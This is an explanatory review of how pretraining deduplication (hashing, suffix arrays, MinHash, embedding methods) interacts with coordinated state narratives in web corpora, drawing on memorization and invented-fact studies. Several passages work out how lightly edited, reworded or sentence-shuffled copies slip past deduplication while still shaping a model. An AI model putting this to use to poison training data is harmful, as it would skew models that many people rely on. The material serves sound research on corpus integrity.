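# How pretraining deduplication affects a language model's susceptibility to coordinated narratives

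## How deduplication works, and what it could change about a model's views

Deduplication removes repeated text from a language model's training data. Repeats are common in text collected from the web because crawlers save the same page year after year, newspapers run the same agency story, and companies paste the same legal notice under every product. Developers remove them because they waste computing time and because a model is more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs many times in the training data. Governments and influence networks often publish one message on many sites, and deduplication will remove some of those copies too, although it was designed for efficiency rather than to counter propaganda.

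It is less obvious whether deduplication changes a model's views. Here, a model's "views" or "beliefs" are the claims it favours consistently across differently worded questions, with no implication of inner conviction. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make the correct next token more likely. A text that occurs a thousand times leads to roughly a thousand such adjustments. Deleting 999 of the copies removes nearly all of those adjustments, but the same claim may still be in the corpus in other words. Post-training then turns the pretrained "base" model into an assistant.

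### From web page to training text

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and releases them in periodic snapshots. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, puts the archive at over 250 billion pages. A page that stays online can appear in dozens of snapshots.

The archive stores raw HTML, in which the article is mixed with menus, adverts and cookie notices, so the next step is to extract the text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained one small model on the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies and another on text they had extracted from the raw pages. The model trained on their own extraction performed better, and they had noticed that Common Crawl's files kept too much menu text. Any menu text left in becomes part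 of the document, so the same article on two sites can reach deduplication as two different texts.

Developers then filter the data, dropping sites on blocklists of spam and pornography, pages in the wrong language, and pages that are too short, too full of symbols or too repetitive. Many also train a classifier to score quality. None of these steps checks facts. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that their model-based filter had removed pages mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and noise, rather than for factual errors or poor opinions. A competently edited propaganda article should pass such a filter easily.

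Deduplication and mixing come next. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the page count at each step. The developers began with 252.6 billion pages from 104 snapshots, and filtering left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, removing near copies to 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages to 9.7 billion. They sorted the remainder into 480 groups, based on 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and drew from the groups in chosen proportions. Because mixing can include a document several times (upsampling) or leave it out, deduplication does not determine how often a model trains on a page, and some developers deliberately put widely copied pages back in.

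Projects differ in the order of the steps and in what they count as a "duplicate". Four methods are common, and they would have quite different effects on a message that someone has spread deliberately.

### Hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one comma almost certainly gives an unrelated one. To remove exact copies, a program computes each document's number and drops the document if that number has already appeared. At web scale even the list of numbers is unwieldy, so Soldaini and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table that always detects a repeat but occasionally flags a new item as one.

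One team hashed web addresses first, because this takes little compute and removes most repeat crawls of the same page. That removed 53.2% of documents, and hashing the text of the rest removed 14.9% of those. Li and colleagues hashed only document text, across twelve years of snapshots, reducing 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Soldaini and colleagues give the same news article in several online newspapers as an example of what this step removes, but it removes the copies only if their extracted texts match exactly. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found two copies of one story that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". They also examined RealNews, a corpus of news articles whose makers had already hashed the first 100 characters of each article and dropped the matches.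 That test misses copies with different datelines, and 13.63% of the articles still had a near duplicate in the corpus, compared with 3.04% in C4, a general web corpus. The difference is relevant here because coordinated messages tend to travel in news.

### Suffix arrays

Often only part of a page is a copy, such as a press release quoted at length in an otherwise original article. Lee and colleagues find these passages with a suffix array. They join the whole corpus into one long string, take every suffix (the text from each position to the end), and sort the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that begin alike are next to each other in the list, so a single pass down it finds every repeat. "Ana" and "anana" are adjacent and both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana".

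On real text, Lee and colleagues looked for passages of at least 50 tokens shared by two documents, and cut the passage from one of them. The rest of that document stays in the corpus, whereas whole-document methods delete all of it. *Olmo 3* set the threshold at 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, and kept at least one occurrence of each passage.

Lines that identify a text's source are often more repetitive than the text itself. Lee and colleagues point out that removing repeated passages could therefore remove only the attribution, so that a model learns the content without its source. They did not test this. A short credit line would fall well under a 50-token threshold, but Soldaini and colleagues also removed repeated paragraphs of any length, and their example is the byline under all the articles by one author. Removing such lines could strip a state news agency's name from most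 of its stories while leaving the stories in the training data.

### MinHash

Finding near-duplicates by comparing every pair of documents is impractical at scale, since ten billion documents make about 5 × 10^19 pairs. MinHash, an algorithm from 1997, avoids this by using short fingerprints of the documents. *LSHBloom* (2024), a paper on a less resource-intensive variant, lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash.

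The method treats a document as the set of its overlapping word sequences, for instance all runs of five consecutive words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is a stricter measure than it sounds. Two articles of equal length that share half their sequences have a similarity of one third.

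The method then applies a hash function to every sequence and keeps only the smallest value for each document. Among all the distinct sequences in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest value. The documents' minimum values match when the sequence with the smallest value occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity, s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimum values, called its signature.

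Comparing signatures pair by pair would still take too long, so the last step is banding. Penedo and colleagues compute 112 values per document and cut the list into 14 bands of 8. A band works as a lookup key: two documents count as duplicates if all 8 values agree in at least one band. The chance that a given band agrees is s^8. The chance that it fails is 1 − s^8, and the chance that all 14 fail is (1 − s^8)^14. With b bands of r values each, then, the probability of catching a pair is

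P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

(Some papers swap the letters b and r.) Lee and colleagues used a much longer signature of 9,000 values, split into 450 bands of 20, and then compared the two texts directly. The table gives the formula's results for both settings, before any direct comparison.

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 (Penedo and colleagues) | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
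| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.11 | 3 in 10 million | effectively zero |

The longer signature takes more computation but gives a sharper cut-off. In both settings, the cut-off is at a similarity of about 0.75, and the chance of a match falls steeply below that.

Light editing is enough to get most copies of an article past MinHash. A 500-word article has 496 five-word sequences, and each changed word alters five of them. Changing one word in twenty, evenly spread, leaves 371 sequences intact. The similarity between the two versions is then 371/621, or about 0.6, and the 14-band setting catches the pair about one time in five. With one word in ten changed, it catches about one pair in 500. Changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact, though a reader would recognise the article at once.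 The bottom row of the table corresponds to two articles of equal length that share a fifth of their sequences, as when two reporters write their own stories around the same long official statement. MinHash will practically never match those. A suffix array would find the statement, if it is long enough, but leave both stories in place.

Merging matches into clusters makes a campaign's lightly edited copies more likely to be removed. Penedo and colleagues do this, so if A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster and only one document survives. In a campaign with hundreds of versions, each page has many chances to match another. If a page had ten other versions, each with a similarity of 0.5 to it, and the comparisons were independent, its chance of matching at least one would be about 42%, compared with 5% for a single version. The comparisons are not quite independent, so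 the real figure would differ. Comparing long word sequences has the opposite effect. Developers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence compared sequences of 13 words for their open model *K2-V2* (2025). At that length, changing every thirteenth word leaves two versions with no sequence in common.

### Embeddings

Hashing, suffix arrays and MinHash all compare wording, and a translation or thorough paraphrase shares almost no wording with the original. *SemDeDup* (Abbas et al., 2023) proposes comparing meaning instead. A pretrained model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For web text, Abbas and colleagues used a language model with 125 million parameters, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes, and took the embedding from the document's last token. The k-means algorithm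 then groups documents with similar embeddings into clusters, so the program doesn't have to search the whole corpus for each document. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of documents at each level of similarity. The matches were wrong 37.5% of the time at similarities between 0.99 and 1.00, 54.5% between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. They then required several matches before deleting a document, which lowered the error rate in the top range to about 28%. They also warn that a threshold tuned for one embedding model means something different for another. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which searched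 training data for reworded test questions, calls cosine similarity a "useful but imperfect proxy" for sameness of meaning.

In the CuraWeb pipeline, MinHash reduced 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and embedding-based deduplication then reduced them to 6.42 billion. Li and colleagues describe two main types of page removed in the second step, templates (such as salary calculators for one US state after another) and successive versions of the same page, so most of these pages do not seem to have been paraphrased opinion. Opinion may be harder to deduplicate, because an article that makes a claim and an article that rebuts it cover the same subject in much the same vocabulary, and their embeddings could well be close together. Li and colleagues graded pairs for redundancy but did not check whether they agreed. A threshold loose enough to catch paraphrases of a narrative might also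 remove some of the rebuttals.

### What makes a narrative coordinated

A coordinated narrative is a claim or framing that one actor causes to appear in many places, whether copied or reworded. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2026) describes how state-coordinated phrasing spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

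Ordinary syndication produces much the same repeated text in a corpus as coordination does. A news agency sells a story to hundreds of papers, each editor decides whether to run it, and the papers usually credit the agency. Syndication differs from coordination in who decides to publish and what the papers tell readers about the source. Comparing five-word sequences reveals neither, so deduplication treats a wire report on an earthquake the same way it treats a ministry's talking points.

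Spam is repetitive too, on a scale few campaigns could match. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence of gushing advice on wedding design 61,036 times in C4. The sentence makes no claim that a model could come to favour. Much of the heaviest repetition on the web is like this. *K2-V2* reports that its clusters of 1,000 or more near duplicates were mostly templates, disclaimers and terms and conditions.

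Many people may also make the same claim because they independently agree, and wording only partly helps to distinguish this from copying. Lee and colleagues observe that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied from the other or both quoted a common source, so a long verbatim match is good evidence of a single origin. A reworded campaign leaves no such evidence, so a hundred paraphrases from one office look like a hundred people who happen to agree. Removing only text with shared wording leaves these paraphrases in the training data. Removing text with shared meaning would catch them, but it would also remove some honest agreement, including agreement on things that are true.

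### Presence, memorization and changed answers

People who worry about propaganda in training data may be worried that the text enters the corpus, that the model can reproduce it, or that the model's answers lean towards its claim. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, needed separate studies to connect these outcomes. They first documented state-coordinated text in open training corpora, then ran pretraining experiments, and then audited the answers of commercial models.

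Researchers measure the presence of known texts in a corpus by searching for documents that match them and reporting the number of matches or their share of the total. The result depends on which stage of the pipeline they search, since a text can be common in the raw crawl and rare after deduplication. The search also requires an open corpus, and the leading commercial developers publish little or nothing about theirs.

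Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word or nearly so. Lee and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 samples with no prompt, and counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that occurs exactly in the training data. They also gave the model the first 32 tokens of a document and checked how closely its continuation matched the real one. Messing, a co-author of the state media study, describes a similar test for political phrases, in which researchers give the model half of a phrase from state-coordinated media and record how often it supplies the other half. They use phrases from ordinary web text as a comparison.

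Researchers measure a shift in a model's answers by asking the same question in many wordings, scoring the stance of each response, and comparing the scores with those of a model that was not trained on the text in question. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a large dataset of state media articles, cites one such result, in which continued pretraining (further training of an existing model on raw text) with Chinese state-coordinated material made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

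Training on a text, being able to reproduce it and adopting its views are different outcomes, and one is weak evidence for another. A text that occurs once in a corpus of trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace. A model that can complete a party slogan may still give a critical account of the party. And a model's answers could shift towards a claim that appeared in its training data in ten thousand wordings, even if the model can't reproduce any of them. This last possibility matters most for deduplication, because developers commonly judge the method by how much it reduces verbatim copying, and it could greatly reduce copying without changing the model's stance at all.

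### Susceptibility

Susceptibility, in what follows, means the shift in a model's stance caused by adding the coordinated documents to its training data, with all other text held fixed. Write D for the other text, N for the coordinated documents, and S(X) for the average stance score, on a fixed set of questions, of a model trained on X. Then

susceptibility = S(D + N) − S(D)

Corpus builders already run experiments of this form, called data ablations. Penedo and colleagues trained models with the same architecture and number of tokens, so that only the data differed. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random starting points and samples, to average out chance differences. They measured benchmark scores, but researchers could ask such models political questions instead.

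To isolate the effect of deduplicating the coordinated documents, one would want to compare three models: one trained on D, one on D plus every copy of those documents, and one on D plus the copies that survive deduplication. Comparing a model trained on a raw corpus with one trained on the deduplicated version doesn't isolate this effect, because deduplicating the whole corpus also removes repeated encyclopedia entries, wire reports and rebuttals, and any of those removals might change the model's stance.

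An experiment on a small sample could also find that deduplication makes no difference to a narrative simply because the sample contained hardly any copies to remove. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times, and drew random samples from it. Nearly every document was unique in a sample of one billion tokens, but most occurred several times in a sample of one trillion.

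Suppose a ministry places an article on 1,000 sites. If they all print the same words, good deduplication leaves one copy. If the ministry has someone write 1,000 versions, each with a different choice for every fifth word, MinHash on five-word sequences leaves all 1,000, because no two versions share a sequence. Deduplication limits how often a model trains on a text, but the ministry can spread a narrative in as many wordings as it can pay for. Whether rewordings add up in training as copies would has to be tested. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that texts with the same meaning push the parameters of more capable models in similar directions. No published study seems to have varied only the deduplication method and then measured a model's stance on a coordinated narrative. The existing evidence covers separate steps between deduplication and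 a model's views, beginning with the effect of deduplication on memorization.

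## Training on deduplicated text: the effect on memorization

Experiments from 2021 and 2022 showed that a model trained on deduplicated text recites much less of its training data. This work is old by the field's standards. Most of the models had between 100 million and 6 billion parameters, and the researchers were worried about privacy and wasted computing time rather than propaganda. But experiments published in 2026 show that models also memorize a passage from altered copies, which deduplication often misses.

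### The first comparison

Lee and colleagues ran both MinHash and their suffix-array search, with its 50-token threshold, on four English datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Documents with a near duplicate | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

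News is the most repetitive of the four datasets. LM1B looks like an exception in the last column only because 90% of its entries are shorter than 50 tokens, too short to match however often they recurred. Most groups of near duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933.

They then trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated passages. After one pass through the data, memorized runs of 50 tokens or more made up 1.926% of the first model's unprompted output, compared with 0.189% for the model trained without near duplicates and 0.138% for the one trained without repeated passages. Later work usually cites this as a "tenfold reduction". After a second pass, which repeated every document, the gap narrowed to between six and nine times, and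 the two models trained on deduplicated text produced more memorized text than before.

Deduplication did not reduce the models' general quality. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and the models trained on deduplicated text matched or beat the original model on most test sets. They did worse only on test documents with near duplicates in the original training data, where the original model had the advantage of having trained on nearly the same text.

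Deduplication didn't entirely remove the effect of repetition. Given the opening of a document that had duplicates in C4, the original model reproduced the rest almost exactly more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models did so less often, but they still copied these documents more than they copied unique ones. Lee and colleagues counted all reproduced text alike, whether it was a phone number, a stock phrase or a public figure's words, so their result gives no separate figure for political text.

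### How recitation grows with the number of copies

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence occurs in a training set and how often a model generates it unprompted. Between one and ten copies, recitation grew roughly with the cube of the number of copies. A sequence with ten copies appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, so deleting nine of the ten copies would cut recitation by a factor of about 1,000. The same pattern held for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and for several sampling methods. Training for twice as many passes roughly tripled recitation at every level of duplication.

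Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

They also tried membership inference, a family of tests that use the probabilities a model gives a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. The tests worked well for sequences that occurred many times but did little better than chance for sequences that occurred once. If deduplication does reduce a campaign's article to a single copy, a model of this size will almost never reproduce it verbatim, and an auditor would struggle to show that the model had trained on it.

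Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a slightly different measure in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave models the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized only if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They sampled passages at every level of duplication from 2 to 900 copies.

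The share of passages that a model could complete rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as many percentage points as going from 2 to 20. This is compatible with the curve of Kandpal and colleagues, which looks steeper because it shows a rate of spontaneous generation. Such a rate can rise a thousandfold, while a share of passages can't exceed 100%.

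Completion rates also rose with model size and prompt length. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model completed 33% of them with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. As a check, Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases that need no memory of the source, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

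A follow-up test by Carlini and colleagues bears most directly on coordinated text. They took the three models that Lee and colleagues had trained and grouped passages by how often they occurred in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, deduplication cut recitation from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference. The models recited passages with 408 or more copies the most, even when the developers had supposedly removed the repeats.

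Carlini and colleagues suspected that the deduplication had been incomplete. A passage with hundreds of identical copies probably has many slightly different ones as well, and a program that looks for exact matches leaves those in. If so, deduplication would be less effective at suppressing a message that appears on several hundred sites. Still, the most repeated text in C4 is largely boilerplate, which varies by a name or a date and is easy to complete, so the result might differ for a news article with 400 copies.

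### What an altered copy is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested how much these altered copies affect memorization. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted 100 of them into 100 public-domain books, one passage per book. Each inserted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then further pretrained several existing models on these books for one pass and measured how well membership inference could distinguish the 100 inserted passages from the 100 held back.

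To express the result in copies, they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies and found the number that gave the same score. Call that number ν. The worth of one altered copy is then

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

where subtracting 1 allows for the original, which is always present. A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy adds as much to the model's memory of the original as an exact copy would, and a ρ of 0 means that it adds nothing. In one run with ten tokens changed per copy, the ten versions together were worth 6.36 exact copies, so each altered copy was worth 5.36/9, or about 0.6.

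Shilov and colleagues altered copies by replacing randomly chosen tokens, each with one of the ten substitutes that a second language model rated most likely in that position. They chose different positions for every copy. The middle column below gives their averages for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and the last column converts these into the combined worth of all ten versions.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Worth of one altered copy | Worth of the original plus nine altered copies |
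|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.1 exact copies |
| 5 | 0.78 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 0.08 | 1.7 |

The often-quoted figure of 0.8 from this work therefore applies to copies with about 5% of their tokens changed. Models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results. With ten tokens replaced, a copy's worth ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 across the four model families.

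Inserting tokens into a copy reduced memorization even less than replacing them. When Shilov and colleagues inserted one random token after every 20 tokens of the original, the copy contributed 0.83 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. With ten random tokens in each gap, it contributed 0.70 times as much. Neither version contains a 50-token run of the original, so suffix-array deduplication with the usual threshold would find nothing to remove. Reordering tokens had a larger effect, and reversing the relative order of 10% of the token pairs lowered a copy's contribution to about 0.53.

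By the arithmetic given earlier for a 500-word article, changing one word in twenty gets a copy past a common MinHash setting about four times in five. On the figures above, it also reduces the copy's effect on memorization by about a fifth. Changing one word in ten gets nearly every copy through and reduces the effect by about a third. The comparison is rough, because tokens are a little shorter than words and MinHash compares whole documents rather than 100-token passages. But it suggests that a network whose editors each adjust a headline, a dateline and a few phrases could keep most of the memorization that identical copies would have produced.

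Shilov and colleagues had three chatbots paraphrase the passages, and a paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. GPT-4o's paraphrases scored highest, apparently because they kept the most of the original wording. Even a copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which garbles the meaning, scored 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. The press summary, Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), describes "partially modified or reworded" text as contributing nearly as much as exact copies, which is true of light edits but not of paraphrases.

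Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mainly on shared wording rather than shared meaning, at least in the models they tested, which had under 3 billion parameters. They caution that larger models trained from scratch may differ. Kazdan and colleagues' result on texts with the same meaning, such as translations, gives some reason to expect this. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model remembers a particular string of words, whereas Kazdan and colleagues examined whether two texts push the model's parameters in the same direction. A paraphrase could do little to help a model memorize a sentence and still reinforce the sentence's claim.

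Altered copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times, searched 5% of the corpus for variants, and scaled the counts up to the full corpus. The average passage had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every version that shared a 50-token run with the original would still have left about 2,500 within 20 edits. The same researchers had earlier reported, in *Mosaic Memory* (2024), that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they collected from the Pile also had a version with at most four tokens changed.

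These searches show that a corpus can go through standard deduplication and still keep thousands of versions of one passage. They started from heavily duplicated text, so they don't show how many variants an ordinary article has. One of the examples from SlimPajama is a set of Wikipedia entries on French communes, all written to the same template.

Applying the hidden-passage experiment to propaganda requires care, because ten copies in 8.8 million tokens of books is equivalent to more than a million copies in a corpus of a trillion tokens, and no ordinary press campaign comes close to that density. An altered copy's effect relative to an exact copy's probably carries over better than the absolute level of memorization, because it barely changed when Shilov and colleagues adjusted the learning rate or used a model twice the size.

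Membership inference also detects fainter traces of memorization than recitation does. Shilov and colleagues prompted a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the first half of a passage and measured how similar its continuation was to the true text. The similarity was 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.20 after ten versions with ten tokens changed, and 0.11 after a single copy. By that measure, the altered copies produced somewhat less than half of the exact copies' gain over a single copy, though results varied widely from passage to passage. Shilov and colleagues mention that someone could use altered copies to make a model memorize biased opinions or misinformation, but they did not test this.

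### The cost of repetition to the model

Developers also have reason to deduplicate because repeated text can make a model worse at everything else. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on data that was 90% unique and 10% repeats of a small sample. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times left a model with 800 million parameters performing about as well as one half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny sample thousands of times, did much less damage.

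Their explanation is based on the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions, which training is meant to reduce. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text and one with 400 million has about 2.2, while perfectly memorized text has a loss of zero. If the larger model uses half its capacity to memorize the repeated tenth of the data, it predicts the rest only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0, so training pushes the model toward memorizing even though this makes it worse on all other text. The damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, where the model can memorize the text but uses much of its capacity to do so. It can't memorize a large sample repeated only a few times, and memorizing a tiny sample repeated very many times takes little capacity.

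Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, far more than a small model needs. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training budgets that grow with model size, as is now standard. They trained six models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on an already deduplicated corpus of educational web text. Again, 10% of the training tokens came from repeated documents, and only the number of repeats varied.

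Loss on held-out text (text kept out of training) again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token sample, and the largest with about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token sample. Across the experiments, the worst setting raised the loss by only 1.0% to 4.2%, but loss falls so slowly with extra computing that making up even a small rise takes much more computing. At its worst setting, the 344-million-parameter model did no better than a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computing, so repetition wasted about a third of the computing. For the smallest model, it wasted 19%.

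It is tempting to extend the trend to frontier models, and the formula shows why one shouldn't. Chudnovsky and colleagues fit the most damaging number of repeats, R, to the number of parameters, N:

R = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)

At around 60 billion parameters, the formula gives a worst case of less than one repeat, which is impossible because a repeated document has to occur at least once. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, and for very large models they treat the formula as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than computing budgets. Their largest model is also a tiny fraction of the size of any frontier model. They repeated whole documents exactly, so the experiment doesn't measure how much edited copies harm a model.

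The repetition is also far greater than an influence campaign could supply. Ten per cent of a one-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, or roughly 150 million articles of 500 words. A real campaign would be far too small to change the average loss noticeably, so a developer who chooses a deduplication method by checking held-out loss would probably not notice that a coordinated narrative had survived it.

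### Reciting a claim and favouring it

These experiments all measured recitation, traces of a text in the model's probabilities, or the quality of predictions on other text, but none measured which side a model favoured when answering a question about a disputed subject.

A model can recite a text without favouring its claims, because a recitation test supplies the opening words and the model predicts how that particular document continues. GPT-Neo models completed open-source licences, computer code and a list of inspirational quotations for Carlini and colleagues, but completing a licence doesn't indicate an opinion on software law. When a model is asked about a war or a government, the likely answer depends on everything in the corpus that discusses the subject, including the rebuttals. A model may even have learned a slogan from articles that quote it in order to attack it. Post-training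 can further separate what a model recites from how it answers questions, since it changes the answers without necessarily erasing the memorized text. So when Llama 3.1 recites an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, or a commercial model completes a Chinese state phrase, the result is good evidence about the training data but only weak evidence about the model's stance.

A model can also favour a claim without reciting any text. For example, models state that Paris is the capital of France without reciting any one page, because thousands of differently worded sentences have made that answer more likely. Thorough rewrites of a false claim could have the same effect, even though each adds little to the model's memory of the others' wording. To test whether models learn a claim better from varied wording than from exact repetition, researchers can invent facts that no model could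 already know and ask about them after training.

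## Invented facts repeated word for word or reworded

When researchers invent a fact, they know exactly how often and in what words a model has trained on it. In most of their experiments, a model learned a fact at least as well from varied wording as from exact copies. The advantage of varied wording ranged from nothing to almost 90 percentage points, depending mainly on how the researchers trained the model and how they asked about the fact.

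### Ten copies or ten paraphrases

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and added the descriptions to its ordinary data. Each training step used a batch of about 4 million tokens. Forty descriptions appeared ten times word for word, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last forty appeared once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without the descriptions.

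The researchers tested the model on sentences with the last few words missing and recorded the probability it gave to the right ending. Some sentences came directly from the description, some paraphrased those, and some required combining several statements.

The probability the model gave to the invented facts jumped after every exposure and then fell until the next. Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, including the paraphrased ones. But the model also lost those gains faster, and by step 2,000 the copied and paraphrased facts had about the same probability.

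Each tenfold increase in the number of training steps since the last peak erased a roughly constant share of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model about 500 billion tokens into its training, that share was 25% on paraphrased sentences when the model had trained on exact copies and 23% when it had trained on paraphrases. On sentences that combined several statements, it was 20% and 15%. If the trend for paraphrased sentences continued, the gain would disappear after roughly 90 billion more tokens in either case. Chang and colleagues suggest that the gains from a fact never accumulate if it recurs less often than some such threshold, however long the training, though they expect the threshold to vary between facts. If so, a narrative would have to keep appearing throughout the training data to have a lasting effect. Models forget common real facts too. In *LMEnt* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter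 model lost some that had appeared more than 1,000 times since the previous test.

Chang and colleagues argue that slower forgetting helps to explain why deduplicated data produces better models. They inferred this from the paraphrased facts and did not compare training on corpora with and without deduplication. The difference in forgetting also did not appear in every condition. It reversed for combined statements late in training, and the 1-billion-parameter model, at the 500-billion-token stage, forgot paraphrased facts faster than copied ones. With a batch one-sixteenth the size, the researchers found no consistent difference. The copied and paraphrased groups also used different facts, and GPT-4's paraphrases were not always complete. In the paper's example, the paraphrase omits a sentence about the wellbeing of Mars' inhabitants, which one of the test items covers.

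The safest reading is that the model learned a fact about as well from ten paraphrases as from ten copies. That is still notable because a paraphrase adds little to a model's memory of the original wording.

### Facts that a model stores but can't use

The differences are much larger when researchers ask direct questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The table gives the average accuracy for a 124-million-parameter model.

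| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The first model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly and could continue any of them correctly, but it couldn't answer questions about them. More repetition did not help, and a model five times larger still failed after 1,350 passes through the same texts. Adding French translations of the biographies raised accuracy to about 40%.

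To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single wording of each biography, the classifier could hardly predict a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding details together (this birth date, then this city, then this university) instead of to the person. A question includes only the person's name, which wasn't enough for the model to recall the employer. When the model had been trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could predict the employer right after the person's name.

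Shuffling an article's sentences is about the easiest edit there is, and it can hide a copy from deduplication. In a 500-word article with 25 sentences, shuffling breaks only the five-word sequences that straddle two sentences, about 96 out of 496. The original and the shuffled version have a similarity of 400/592, or 0.68, and the 14-band MinHash setting described earlier would detect the pair a little under half the time. A suffix-array search for repeated runs of 50 tokens would find almost nothing, because most sentences are shorter than that.

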